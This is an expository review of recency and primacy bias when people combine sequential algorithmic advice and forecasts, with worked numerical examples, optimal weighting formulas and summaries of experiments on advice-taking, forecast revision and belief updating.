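# Recency bias in weighing sequential recommendations and algorithmic advice

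## What recency bias is and where it can enter a sequence of advice

Recency bias is a tendency to give the latest item in a sequence more weight than it deserves. Psychologists and economists have looked for it in mock jurors, gamblers and people guessing which box a handful of beads came from. Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation that a model gives to a person who makes the final decision. Recency bias is relevant to such advice because it often arrives a piece at a time.

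Suppose four models score a hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100, and a nurse must call a doctor if the score is 70 or above. The models are equally reliable and their errors are independent, so each score should get a quarter of the weight. Their scores are 60, 70, 50 and 90, which average 67.5, so the nurse does not need to call. Now suppose the nurse instead takes the first score as a starting estimate and moves halfway towards each new one.

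| Order of arrival | After the first score | After the second | After the third | After the fourth | Call a doctor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 70, 50, 90 | 60 | 65 | 57.5 | 73.75 | Yes |
| 90, 50, 70, 60 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 65 | No |

Whether the doctor comes depends only on the order of the scores. Moving the estimate halfway toward each new score gives the last of the four scores half of the total weight and the first an eighth, so the 90 counts four times as much at the end as at the beginning. Of the 24 possible orders, eight produce a final estimate of 70 or above. With the scores reversed, the nurse makes the right decision, but the estimate is 2.5 points too low, so a count of wrong decisions would understate the distortion.

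A *recency effect* occurs when a later item influences a judgment more than it would if it came earlier. *Recency bias* is a recency effect larger than the structure of the information justifies. A *primacy effect* occurs when an earlier item influences a judgment more than it would if it came later. Recency and primacy effects can occur together. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviews experiments in which the earliest items outweighed those in the middle of a sequence, and others in which the latest items did. The typical experiment compares one sequence with its reverse, and Benjamin points out that this design shows only which effect is stronger. A finding of "no order effect" may therefore mean that the two effects cancelled out.

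*Negative recency* is the expectation that the opposite of what has just happened will happen next, as in the gambler's fallacy. Benjamin cites a survey in which a representative sample of Germans estimated the chance of heads after a run of coin flips that ended in three heads. Sixty per cent gave the correct answer of one half, 21% gave a lower figure and 9% a higher one. Someone who thinks a model is "due" a correct prediction after three misses reasons in the same way, and is influenced by the latest outcomes in the wrong direction.

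### When a recency effect is a bias

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for judging order effects. In its odds form, a person multiplies the current odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence, which is how many times more likely that item is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, two independent items, one that triples the odds and one that halves them, change even odds to 1.5 to 1 in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product.

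A person can depart from this rule without showing recency bias. Someone who treats every item as weaker than it is will reach the same wrong belief in either order. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* sets out a model in which recency arises because people give too little weight at each step to the belief they already hold, so the earlier evidence behind it loses influence. Their final answer is therefore more confident when the beads that point to the right box come late in the sequence than when the same beads come early.

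All of this assumes that old and new items are equally informative, as they are in a *stationary process*, one whose underlying rates do not change over time. *Psychological AI* (2023) discusses an example from the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, in which a buyer is choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. Among several hundred of these cars, one Volvo and a dozen Saabs have broken down, and yesterday a neighbour's new Volvo broke down too. Nisbett and Ross argue that one more breakdown barely alters the record, so the buyer should still choose the Volvo. They are right if Volvos have not changed, but if the factory changed the gearbox last month, the neighbour's car may be the most relevant one in the sample.

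Experiments support both points. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* found that people predicting a series of random binary events leaned towards recent outcomes even though the probabilities never changed, so the recency effect there was a bias. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* fitted learning models to choices made while conditions were shifting. A higher learning rate (the fraction of the gap between the current estimate and the newest item that each update closes) went with faster adaptation. We therefore can't tell whether a recency effect in someone's behaviour is a bias without knowing how stable the process is.

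A recency bias can be clear in a final judgment but hard to trace to any one step. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave mock jurors four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence about one criminal case. Among the 81 jurors who gave a new judgment after every item, the mean final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. The evidence was the same, so the order should not have mattered. Yet the ratings did not differ reliably at any single step from what Bayes' rule gives when applied to each juror's own previous rating and own view of the new item's strength. Exact Bayesian updating cannot produce an order effect if each item's strength is fixed, so order must have entered through how strong each item seemed when it arrived, or through errors too small to detect at a single step.

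### Three kinds of sequence

How much weight the latest piece of algorithmic advice deserves depends on what the pieces are.

The recommendations may be **separate predictions about one case**, like the nurse's four scores. Hütter and Ache (2016) study a human counterpart in *Seeking advice*, where people sample others' opinions before making a judgment. If the sources are equally reliable and independent, their order carries no information. The score of 90 may have come last only because the model that produced it runs on a slower server.

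They may be **successive revisions of one forecast**. Suppose a flood model estimates the chance that a river will burst its banks on Saturday. It gives 30% on Monday, 50% on Wednesday and 80% on Friday. Friday's run uses all of Monday's data plus four more days of rainfall. Averaging the three figures gives 53%, but it counts Monday's data three times. If each revision makes good use of all the earlier data, the forecast to act on is 80%. A resident who starts at 30% and moves halfway to each new figure reaches only 60% by Friday. This gives the latest figure too little weight, although the same habit gave it too much in the hospital example.

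The sequence may also be **a model's record of hits and misses**. A person then judges the model first and the case at hand only afterwards. Suppose a bank's fraud detector has been right on 18 of its last 20 alerts, and both misses are the most recent. If the process is stationary, the record is best summarized as 90% accuracy, wherever the misses fall. If fraudsters changed their methods last week, the two misses may be better evidence of the detector's current accuracy than the 18 hits. Sarnoff illustrates the stationary case with a manager who starts with identical beliefs about two new employees. One does well on a first task and badly on a second, and the other does the reverse. The manager should end with the same opinion of both. Participants in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* formed such opinions about forecasters, judging agents' ability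 from how well the agents predicted the movements of an asset.

Some reaction to recent misses is reasonable even when the adviser's accuracy has not changed. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* found that people tend to expect a streak to continue when they are unsure of the underlying rate, and interpreted this as sensible learning about that rate. A bank clerk who does not yet know how accurate a fraud detector is should rate it lower after two misses. The clerk would show recency bias by rating it lower than if the same two misses had come first.

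People can easily mistake one kind of sequence for another. If a screen lists 60, 70, 50 and 90 without labels, the nurse has to guess whether four models each ran once or one model ran four times. The right estimate is 67.5 in the first case and close to 90 in the second, so the nurse's estimate of 73.75 is wrong in both.

### How experimenters measure the pull of advice

Most research on advice uses a procedure called the judge-advisor system. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran it with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. Each student first typed a best estimate for every question. The computer then repeated each question and showed the student's earlier answer beside another student's estimate, picked at random from a pool of 50, and the student gave a final answer. Students never saw the correct dates, and they earned a small bonus for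 each final answer that was more accurate than average.

The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Yaniv's sample question is when the Suez Canal opened. The student's first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. If the student settles on 1885, the answer has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 20/75, or about 0.27. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, 1 means the student adopted it, and 0.5 means both estimates counted equally. Equal weighting would have given 1867 or 1868, close to the correct answer of 1869. The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

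*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) later pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a slightly higher figure. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. The advisor in such experiments may be a person or an algorithm. In both cases, the weight of advice measures *reliance*, how far a decision follows the advice, which can differ from the trust that people report.

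An average weight can mislead, because if seven people ignore a piece of advice and three adopt it outright, the mean is 0.3 even though nobody moved 30% of the way. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates these choices. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Advice can also have an effect when its weight is zero. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reported experiments in which advice close to a person's own estimate often left the estimate unchanged but raised the person's confidence in it.

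In the basic procedure, people make a numerical estimate and then receive another as advice, yet they give the advice less weight than their own estimate. This is weak evidence against recency bias, because one of the numbers is the person's own and the order never varies. To find recency bias, an experimenter has to present the same piece of advice early to some people and late to others, and compare its weight in the two positions. Someone may well discount advice in general and still favour the last piece. For example, if four pieces of advice together receive a weight of 0.3, the fourth may account for 0.2 of it.

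### Recall, anchoring and recommender software

Memory researchers use "recency effect" for a different finding, that people recall the last items on a list especially well. People's conclusions don't always follow from what they remember best, as a summary by the Bonn Institute notes. But memory can be one source of a recency effect in judgment. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite Hastie and Park, who argued that people tend to give the latest information more weight when they have to reconstruct a judgment from memory. A nurse who can see all four scores on the screen doesn't need to recall them, but can still overweight the fourth.

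Anchoring gives too much weight to the start of a sequence rather than the end. Bond and colleagues, following Tversky and Kahneman, describe it as starting from an initial value and adjusting it. When the adjustment is too small, the first number dominates, which is a primacy effect. The nurse's scores can produce either error, depending on how far the nurse moves towards each new score. If the nurse moves only a tenth of the way each time, the original order ends at 62.9 and the reversed order at 82.0. Order again decides whether the doctor is called, but now the reversed order, which starts with the 90, leads to the call.

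Software engineers use the phrase in a third sense. In their field, "sequential recommendation" means predicting which product or film a user will want next from their past clicks, and "recency bias" means that the software gives too much weight to the latest clicks. Oh and Cho (2024), in *Measuring Recency Bias In Sequential Recommendation Systems*, measure it as the share of sessions in which the last item the user touched reappears among the top ten suggestions. On a dataset of sports goods, that share ranged from 9% to 99% across six models. Removing the last item from the list raised one model's score for ranking quality by 43%. This bias is in the software and would exist even if every customer weighed the ten suggestions evenly.

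## How much weight the latest item deserves

The nurse's four risk scores deserved equal weight because the four models were equally accurate and their errors were independent. Real models often differ in accuracy or make correlated errors, and then some scores deserve more weight than others. That weight should still depend on which model produced the score, regardless of the order in which the scores arrive.

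### Separate predictions about one case

Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research. Their method assumes that the forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. It then picks the weights that give the combined forecast the smallest error variance, or average squared error. For two forecasts the result is

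weight on forecast 1 = (v₂ − c) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two error variances and c is the covariance of the errors, which is positive when the forecasts tend to err in the same direction. Forecast 2 gets the rest of the weight.

If the errors are independent, c is zero and each forecast's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance, however many forecasts there are. Suppose the model that gave the score of 90 typically makes errors half as large as the others do. Its error variance is a quarter of theirs, so its weight should be 4/7, four times the 1/7 given to each of the others. The best estimate rises from 67.5 to 77, so the nurse should call the doctor.

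If all four models are equally accurate, but the two that gave 60 and 50 learned from the same patient records and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, those two partly repeat each other and deserve less weight. The best weights are 0.2 for each of them and 0.3 for each of the other two, which gives an estimate of 70. A large overlap can push a weight below zero. If forecast 1's errors are typically twice as large as forecast 2's and the correlation between them is 0.8, forecast 1 deserves a weight of −1/3. When forecast 1 is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, forecast 2 by less, so the best estimate is below both.

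*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that equal weights are still best if the forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. If that correlation is positive, the average is less reliable than an average of the same number of independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, four forecasts are only as precise as 1.6 independent ones.

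People rarely know these variances and correlations, and weights estimated from a short track record have their own errors. In practice, equal weights are often hard to beat, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a simple average treats the forecasts as exchangeable, so swapping which source gave which figure would not change the conclusion. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for a nurse who knows nothing about the four models.

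### Successive revisions of one forecast

The formula for two forecasts gives a very different answer for the flood model, whose Friday run uses all of Monday's data and more. Monday's error consists of the part that Friday's forecast corrects and the part that remains, which is Friday's error. If Friday's forecast makes the best use of its data, these parts are uncorrelated, since any correlation could have been used to remove more of the error. The covariance c between Monday's error and Friday's therefore equals Friday's error variance, v₂, and setting c = v₂ in the formula gives Monday's forecast a weight of zero.

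In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Past revisions of an efficient forecast don't help predict the next one. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests successive revisions were positively correlated. Upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, so the forecasts were adjusting too slowly. The latest forecast in such a series deserves a weight above 100%, because the best estimate lies beyond it, in the direction of the last change.

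An efficient estimate can still need large revisions. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro studied preliminary figures for US gross national product (GNP). If the first figure showed no growth over a quarter, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would be between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. Yet nobody could have forecast the revisions, which implies that the preliminary figures made efficient use of the data available.

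A record of past cases shows how far to depart from the latest forecast. Each case has a last revision (the latest forecast minus the one before) and a remaining gap (the outcome minus the latest forecast). A straight line through the origin, fitted to these cases, predicts the gap from the revision. If its slope is b, the best blend of the two forecasts puts a weight of 1 + b on the latest and −b on the one before. The flood forecast rose from 50% to 80% at its last revision, so with a slope of zero the best estimate is 80%. A slope of 0.2 suggests that the model revises too little and raises the estimate to 86%. A slope of −0.3 suggests that it revises too much and lowers the estimate to 71%.

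Jumpiness can come from the model itself. In *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, Klee and Xia (2025) measured how much a single model's forecasts vary when its inputs stay fixed. This variation adds to the revisions but provides no new information. Combining several models made the forecasts steadier with little or no loss of accuracy.

Averaging the latest forecast with earlier ones for the same date can also help. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) tested this on four datasets in *On Forecast Stability*. The blend was steadier and more accurate than the latest forecast on some datasets, and much steadier but slightly less accurate on the others. They note that the winning entry in the M5 forecasting competition also averaged forecasts made at different times.

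Weather forecasters have used the same idea for decades. Hoffman and Kalnay, in *Lagged average forecasting, an alternative to Monte Carlo forecasting*, averaged forecasts that started from different times. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, advise weighting more recent forecasts more heavily at short range, although they use equal weights in their own benchmark for simplicity. A likely reason for the advice is that a day of fresh data removes much of the error from a two-day forecast but little from a ten-day one.

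Whether revisions help depends on what is being forecast. *Do revisions improve forecasts?* (Cho, 2002) found that they improved economists' forecasts of short-term interest rates and the exchange rate, but not of GDP growth or inflation. If a revised forecast is no more accurate than the original, the average of the two will usually be more accurate than either, because their errors partly cancel.

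A forecast that seldom changes can also look more reliable than it is. *AICON* (2026), which describes a machine-learning weather model in daily use, suggests that forecasters may find consistent forecasts more trustworthy. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites weather-forecast research that found only a weak correlation between jumpiness and error.

### The learning-rate rule

Many sequences consist of repeated observations of one quantity, such as monthly audits of a model's accuracy. A person can keep a running estimate with one rule:

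new estimate = old estimate + A × (new item − old estimate)

With a learning rate of A, each update gives the new item a weight of A and the old estimate a weight of 1 − A. Every later update multiplies the item's weight by 1 − A, so an item k steps back has a weight of A(1 − A)^k. Starting from the newest item, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on when A = 0.5, and 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on when A = 0.1. *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting* calls the method "easy, quick and cheap", since it needs only the latest observation and the previous estimate.

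If the process is stationary, a fixed learning rate wastes old data. Suppose each observation has independent noise with variance σ². The variance of a weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and in the long run that sum is

A² + A²(1 − A)² + A²(1 − A)⁴ + … = A ÷ (2 − A)

If someone moves their estimate a fraction A of the way toward each new observation, the estimate's variance settles at σ²A/(2 − A), where σ² is the variance of a single independent observation. A plain average of n observations has a variance of σ²/n. The two variances are equal when n = (2 − A)/A, which is 3 for A = 0.5 and 19 for A = 0.1. After five years of monthly audits, someone who always moves halfway to the newest result has an estimate no more precise than the average of any three audits.

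Equal weighting requires a learning rate that falls with each item: 1 for the first, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. With these rates, the nurse's estimate goes from 60 to 65, back to 60 and then to 67.5, the correct average. A low fixed rate doesn't weight the items in a short sequence equally, because the first item serves as the starting estimate and keeps most of the weight. With A = 0.1, the first of the four scores still has 73% of the weight at the end. The final estimate is only as precise as an average of 1.8 scores, compared with 2.9 for a nurse whose estimate moves halfway to each new score.

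### A quantity that drifts

If the true value takes a small random step between observations, old observations gradually go out of date and the best learning rate stops falling. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) sets out the solution, which comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The solution depends only on q, the variance of the drift in one step divided by the variance of the noise in one observation.

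To derive the best rate, measure all variances in units of the noise variance, and let P be the variance of the estimate's error just before a new observation. The observation's own error variance is 1, so weighting by accuracy gives it a share of A = P/(P + 1). This update reduces the error variance to A, and the next step of drift raises it to A + q. In the long run the cycle repeats exactly, so P = A + q. Substituting this into the formula for A gives A² + qA − q = 0, and the positive solution is

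A = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) ÷ 2

| q | Typical drift per step, relative to the noise | Best learning rate | Combined weight of the latest three items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | One tenth | 0.10 | 26% |
| 0.1 | About a third | 0.27 | 61% |
| 1 | Equal | 0.62 | 94% |

Someone who always moves halfway overreacts in the first two cases and underreacts in the third.

Suppose a hospital checks 100 of a model's predictions each month, and about 90% are correct. Chance alone then moves the monthly figure by about 3 percentage points. If the model's true accuracy drifts by about 1 point a month, q is 1/9 and the best learning rate is 0.28. A month at 84% should then lower an estimate of 90% to 88.3%.

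The learning rate should be higher at first, when the person knows little. With q = 0.1 and no prior knowledge, the best rates for the first four items are 1, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.33, and later rates fall towards 0.27. If q is zero, the best rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which give every item equal weight.

Patterns other than drift can also make the latest item especially informative. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck asked people to diagnose hypothetical patients with one of two invented diseases. In one condition, each patient had a 70% chance of having the same disease as the patient before. Before participants considered the symptoms, the previous diagnosis should have shifted the odds from even to 2.3 to 1 in favour of the same disease. In another condition, the chance of a repeat was 30%, so the same odds favoured the other disease and negative recency was correct. When the chance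 was 50%, the previous diagnosis should have had no influence. Participants adjusted to the pattern they saw.

### After an abrupt change

A software update can change a model overnight. A user whose learning rate is suited to slow drift could take months to catch up, so they should give older evidence less weight as soon as they learn of a new version. How much less depends on how much updates usually change the model's performance.

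Suppose a bank's fraud detector was right on 90% of 400 alerts before an update, and the bank has checked 10 alerts since. If the update didn't change the detector's accuracy, all 410 alerts count equally, so the old record should get 98% of the weight. Now suppose updates typically move accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down. The error variance of the old record as an estimate of the new version's accuracy rises from 2.25 to 27.25 squared points, compared with about 90 for the 10 new alerts. Weighting each record by the inverse of its variance gives the old record 77% of the weight, and each new alert counts 12 times as much as an old one. Once the bank has checked 100 new alerts, the old record should get only 25%.

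Discarding the old record entirely is usually a mistake. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, compared ways of forecasting US output and inflation after a sudden change in the economy, and found that keeping all the earlier data often gave the most accurate forecasts. New versions of a model may behave differently from an economy, but in both cases a few new observations are noisy evidence.

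### Testing whether probabilities move too much

The benchmarks so far require some knowledge of the evidence, but the test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) needs only the probabilities a person or model gave for a yes-or-no event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting belief, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

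The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

People who update correctly cannot expect their own probability to rise or fall, because if they did, they would already have changed it. The average of p′ is therefore p, so the right-hand side averages zero. A positive average means the probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%.

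If the river floods after the forecasts of 30%, 50% and 80%, the probability moves to 100%. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04, so total movement is 0.17. Uncertainty falls from 0.21 to zero, so movement is 0.04 less than the fall in uncertainty. If the river doesn't flood, the last change is from 80% to zero, and total movement is 0.77, which is 0.56 more than the fall in uncertainty. The forecasts are identical in both cases, and even when 80% is the correct probability, there is no flood one time in five.

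Even a perfect forecaster's total movement can differ from the initial uncertainty on every path, because the two need to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone estimating the chance that two coin tosses will both come up heads. The estimate starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 3/16. Total movement will be 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails, which averages 3/16. A single path is evidence of incorrect updating only when its movement is extremely high. For example, someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Very little movement on a single path can never show whether the forecaster updated correctly.

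The test therefore averages over many paths. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3 across the dataset. They divide average movement by the average fall in uncertainty, so the benchmark is 1. The ratio was 1.20 for 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events, or 20% too much movement. It was 1.046 for a sports betting market. It was 0.931 for an algorithm that updates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game, so the algorithm's estimates moved slightly too little. People who weigh such advice perfectly could still end up with the algorithm's error.

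Excess movement is compatible with recency bias but does not prove it. Neglecting earlier beliefs and reading too much into each new item can both produce excess movement. Random error in the reported probabilities also inflates movement, by twice the error variance at each step. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the forecasters' errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points around a belief of 50% to explain the whole excess, and they thought errors that large were implausible.

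Correcting for such noise matters when researchers apply the test to language models. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose which experiments to run next, and estimated the models' beliefs from their reasoning and their choices. After the correction, all five still overreacted to new data, most strongly when the first results arrived. The study also corrected a related measure from *Martingale Score* (2025), which checks whether a model's prior belief predicts the direction of its next update. Without the correction, even a perfectly rational agent can appear to overreact.

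The test does not work on a series of estimates alone, such as the nurse's risk scores. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without knowing how uncertain each estimate was, we can't rule out that some pattern of evidence made the path of expected values likely, however erratic it is. For forecasts that give a full range of outcomes with their probabilities, such as forecasts of a river's height, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) offers a test that also uses only the revisions.

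### Choosing a benchmark

1. If different models predict the same case from the same state of knowledge, ignore the order. Use equal weights unless a long track record shows that some models are more accurate or share their errors.
2. If one model has updated its forecast with new data, use the latest figure. Blend in earlier figures only if past outcomes tended to fall back towards them, and go beyond the latest figure if past revisions were too small.
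3. If the items are repeated observations of something stable, including a model's hits and misses, average them all. If it drifts, estimate q and use the matching learning rate. After a known change such as a software update, discount the older observations immediately.
4. If the items are probabilities for yes-or-no events and the evidence behind them is unknown, collect many series and compare their average movement with the average fall in uncertainty.
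5. If the display doesn't show whether the figures come from several models or from one model run several times, find out before combining them.

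## When the last item dominates and when the first does

How people weigh a sequence depends on things that should make no difference, such as whether they give their opinion after every item or only once at the end. The best-known theory of these effects is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in full in 1992. It predicts a recency effect in some tasks, a primacy effect in others and no order effect in the rest. Its predictions have held up fairly well for people who revise their judgment after every item, but not for people who make a single judgment at the end.

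### How the model works

The model describes a person who holds a belief between 0 and 1, takes in one new item and adjusts:

new belief = current belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

Every adjustment starts from the current belief, which acts as an anchor. In the model, the adjustment also depends on which of two ways the person encodes the item. Someone estimating a quantity treats the item as a value to average in. The reference point is then the current belief, and the formula becomes the learning-rate rule. Someone evaluating a claim judges whether the item counts for or against it. The item then has a value between −1 and +1 and the reference point is zero, so any item in favour raises the belief.

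The same item can have opposite effects under the two encodings. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient's risk is 80 out of 100, and another model returns a score of 70. A nurse who is averaging will lower the estimate, but one who is deciding whether the patient is in danger will take the 70 as further evidence of danger.

When people evaluate a claim, how much an item changes their belief also depends on their current belief. An item in favour raises the belief in proportion to the remaining doubt (1 − belief), and an item against lowers it in proportion to the belief itself. The higher the belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it, which *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes as a contrast or surprise effect. The table shows how belief changes for someone who starts at 0.5 and receives two equally strong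 items, one for the claim (+0.4) and one against it (−0.4).

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For, then against | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

In both orders the first item moves the belief by 0.20 and the second by 0.28. The second item has more effect because good news leaves more belief for bad news to reduce, and bad news leaves more doubt for good news to remove. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong but opposing items would cancel out, leaving the person at 0.5.

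The gap of 0.16 between the two orders does not depend on the starting belief. Let s be that belief, a the strength of the item in favour and b the strength of the item against. The final belief is s(1 − a)(1 − b) + a if the favourable item comes last, and s(1 − a)(1 − b) + a(1 − b) if it comes first, so the difference is ab. With two items of strength 0.2, the gap would be only 0.04, and many experiments would be too small to detect it.

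If all the items point the same way, their order doesn't affect the final belief. Each favourable item removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt, so items of +0.4 and +0.2 reduce an initial doubt of 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, giving a belief of 0.76 in either order. This holds only for people who are evaluating a claim. Someone who instead starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each value in turn finishes at 0.65 if the values are 0.9 and then 0.6, and at 0.725 if the order is reversed.

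### When the model predicts recency, primacy or neither

With a *step-by-step response*, people give a judgment after every item, and the contrast effect gives more weight to the later of two conflicting items. With an *end-of-sequence response*, they give one judgment after seeing everything. In the simplest case, the model assumes that they take the first item as the anchor, combine the others into a single impression and adjust the anchor once.

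The nurse's four risk scores were 60, 70, 50 and 90. When the nurse moved halfway towards each new score, the estimate ended at 73.75 with the 90 last and at 65 with the order reversed. Suppose the nurse instead keeps the first score in mind, averages the other three and moves halfway towards that average. The estimate is now 65 with the 90 last and 75 with the 90 first. The scores and the size of each adjustment are the same, but the recency effect has become a primacy effect.

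Combining many items at the end strains memory. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore expected people with complex material, such as the evidence in a trial, to update their beliefs as they read, whether they are asked for a judgment after each item or only at the end. That would produce recency in both cases.

They also expected people to become less sensitive to new items as a series goes on, which favours the early ones. If the second item in the example above has only half its normal strength, the belief ends at 0.56 when the favourable item comes first and at 0.44 when it comes last, which is a primacy effect. Recency changes to primacy when the second item falls below about 71% of its normal strength.

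| Material | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short series, simple items, mixed evidence | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items, mixed evidence | Recency | Recency |
| Short series, simple items, consistent evidence | No order effect | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items, consistent evidence | No order effect | No order effect |
| Long series | Shift towards primacy | Primacy |

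Hogarth and Einhorn classed a series as short if it had up to 12 items and long if it had 17 or more. Most sequences of algorithmic advice about a single case would be short.

### Tests on auditors, doctors and mock jurors

In an early test, reported in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) gave detailed audit scenarios to 251 experienced auditors in four experiments. The evidence was all favourable in the first experiment and all unfavourable in the second, and order made no significant difference in either. The other two experiments used mixed evidence. With two pieces of evidence, auditors who gave a judgment after each piece showed a recency effect, but those who gave only a final judgment did not. With four pieces, both groups showed the effect.

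Tubbs and colleagues took the results as support for the model, and the difference between two and four pieces of evidence does fit the idea that people with more material update as they go. But for mixed evidence, the model predicts primacy when the material is simple and recency when it is complex, and the final judgments about two pieces matched neither prediction. The experiments also averaged only about 63 auditors each, so the experiments with consistent evidence could have missed a small order effect.

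Doctors showed recency with both kinds of response. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), doctors read about a patient and estimated the probabilities of a brain tumour and of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The patient had a history of lung cancer, which can spread to the brain. Both more and less experienced doctors thought a transient ischemic attack less likely when they learned of the cancer at the end of the case than at the beginning.

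The study counts the recency in final judgments as evidence against the model, which predicts primacy in those judgments when the material is simple. A defender could reply that a medical case is complex, and that the model predicts recency for complex material. Hogarth and Einhorn define complexity by the amount of information and the familiarity of the task, which allows both readings. This makes the model hard to refute if the material can be classified as simple or complex after the results are known.

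That reply doesn't work for the mock jurors in Qiao and Lagnado's study, because a criminal case with eight items of evidence is complex by the same definition. The 81 jurors who responded step by step showed recency in both their verdicts and their ratings of guilt. Another 78 read the same evidence in two blocks of four items and gave a judgment after each block. The model predicts recency for them too, but neither their final ratings nor their verdicts differed reliably between the two orders.

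A second study, with 93 jurors, mixed the two procedures. Jurors judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's evidence as one block. Their mean estimate of the probability of guilt was 60.7% when the prosecution came second and 55.4% when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency appears only when people judge the last set of evidence item by item. The data don't settle this, because they are compatible with any gap from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency. The first study is better evidence that response mode matters, because it randomly assigned jurors to the two procedures and found that the effect of order differed between them.

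The jurors' judgments were inaccurate even without an order effect. Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each block of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, and used the answers to calculate what each juror should have concluded. In the first study, jurors who read the defence evidence as a block at the end should have arrived at a 63% probability of guilt by their own ratings, but their average was 50%. In the second study, the figures were 70% and 55%. The jurors may have found it hard to rate four items at once, or left out evidence that did not fit their view of the case.

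Earlier legal experiments conflict on the direction of the effect. Among those that Qiao and Lagnado review, some found more guilty verdicts when incriminating testimony came first, and others found more when it came from the last witness. One found recency in ratings of guilt but not in convictions. In *Belief Revision in Accounting*, Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) describe similarly mixed findings and note that most accounting studies examine one factor at a time. This is a poor way to test a model whose predictions depend on combinations of response mode, complexity, length and consistency.

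### Whether training and experience help

Recency can persist despite instruction. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) trained participants to understand the task as fully as possible and to assess each piece of evidence better, but the participants still showed a significant recency effect.

In the same study, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in subjective value, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. The model did not predict this, because it implies no order effect when people evaluate a claim using consistent evidence. Participants may have been averaging instead. If someone moves a fraction A of the way towards each of two items in turn, reversing the items changes the final estimate by A² times the difference between them. A strong and a weak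 item in favour would then produce a recency effect, just as two conflicting items do.

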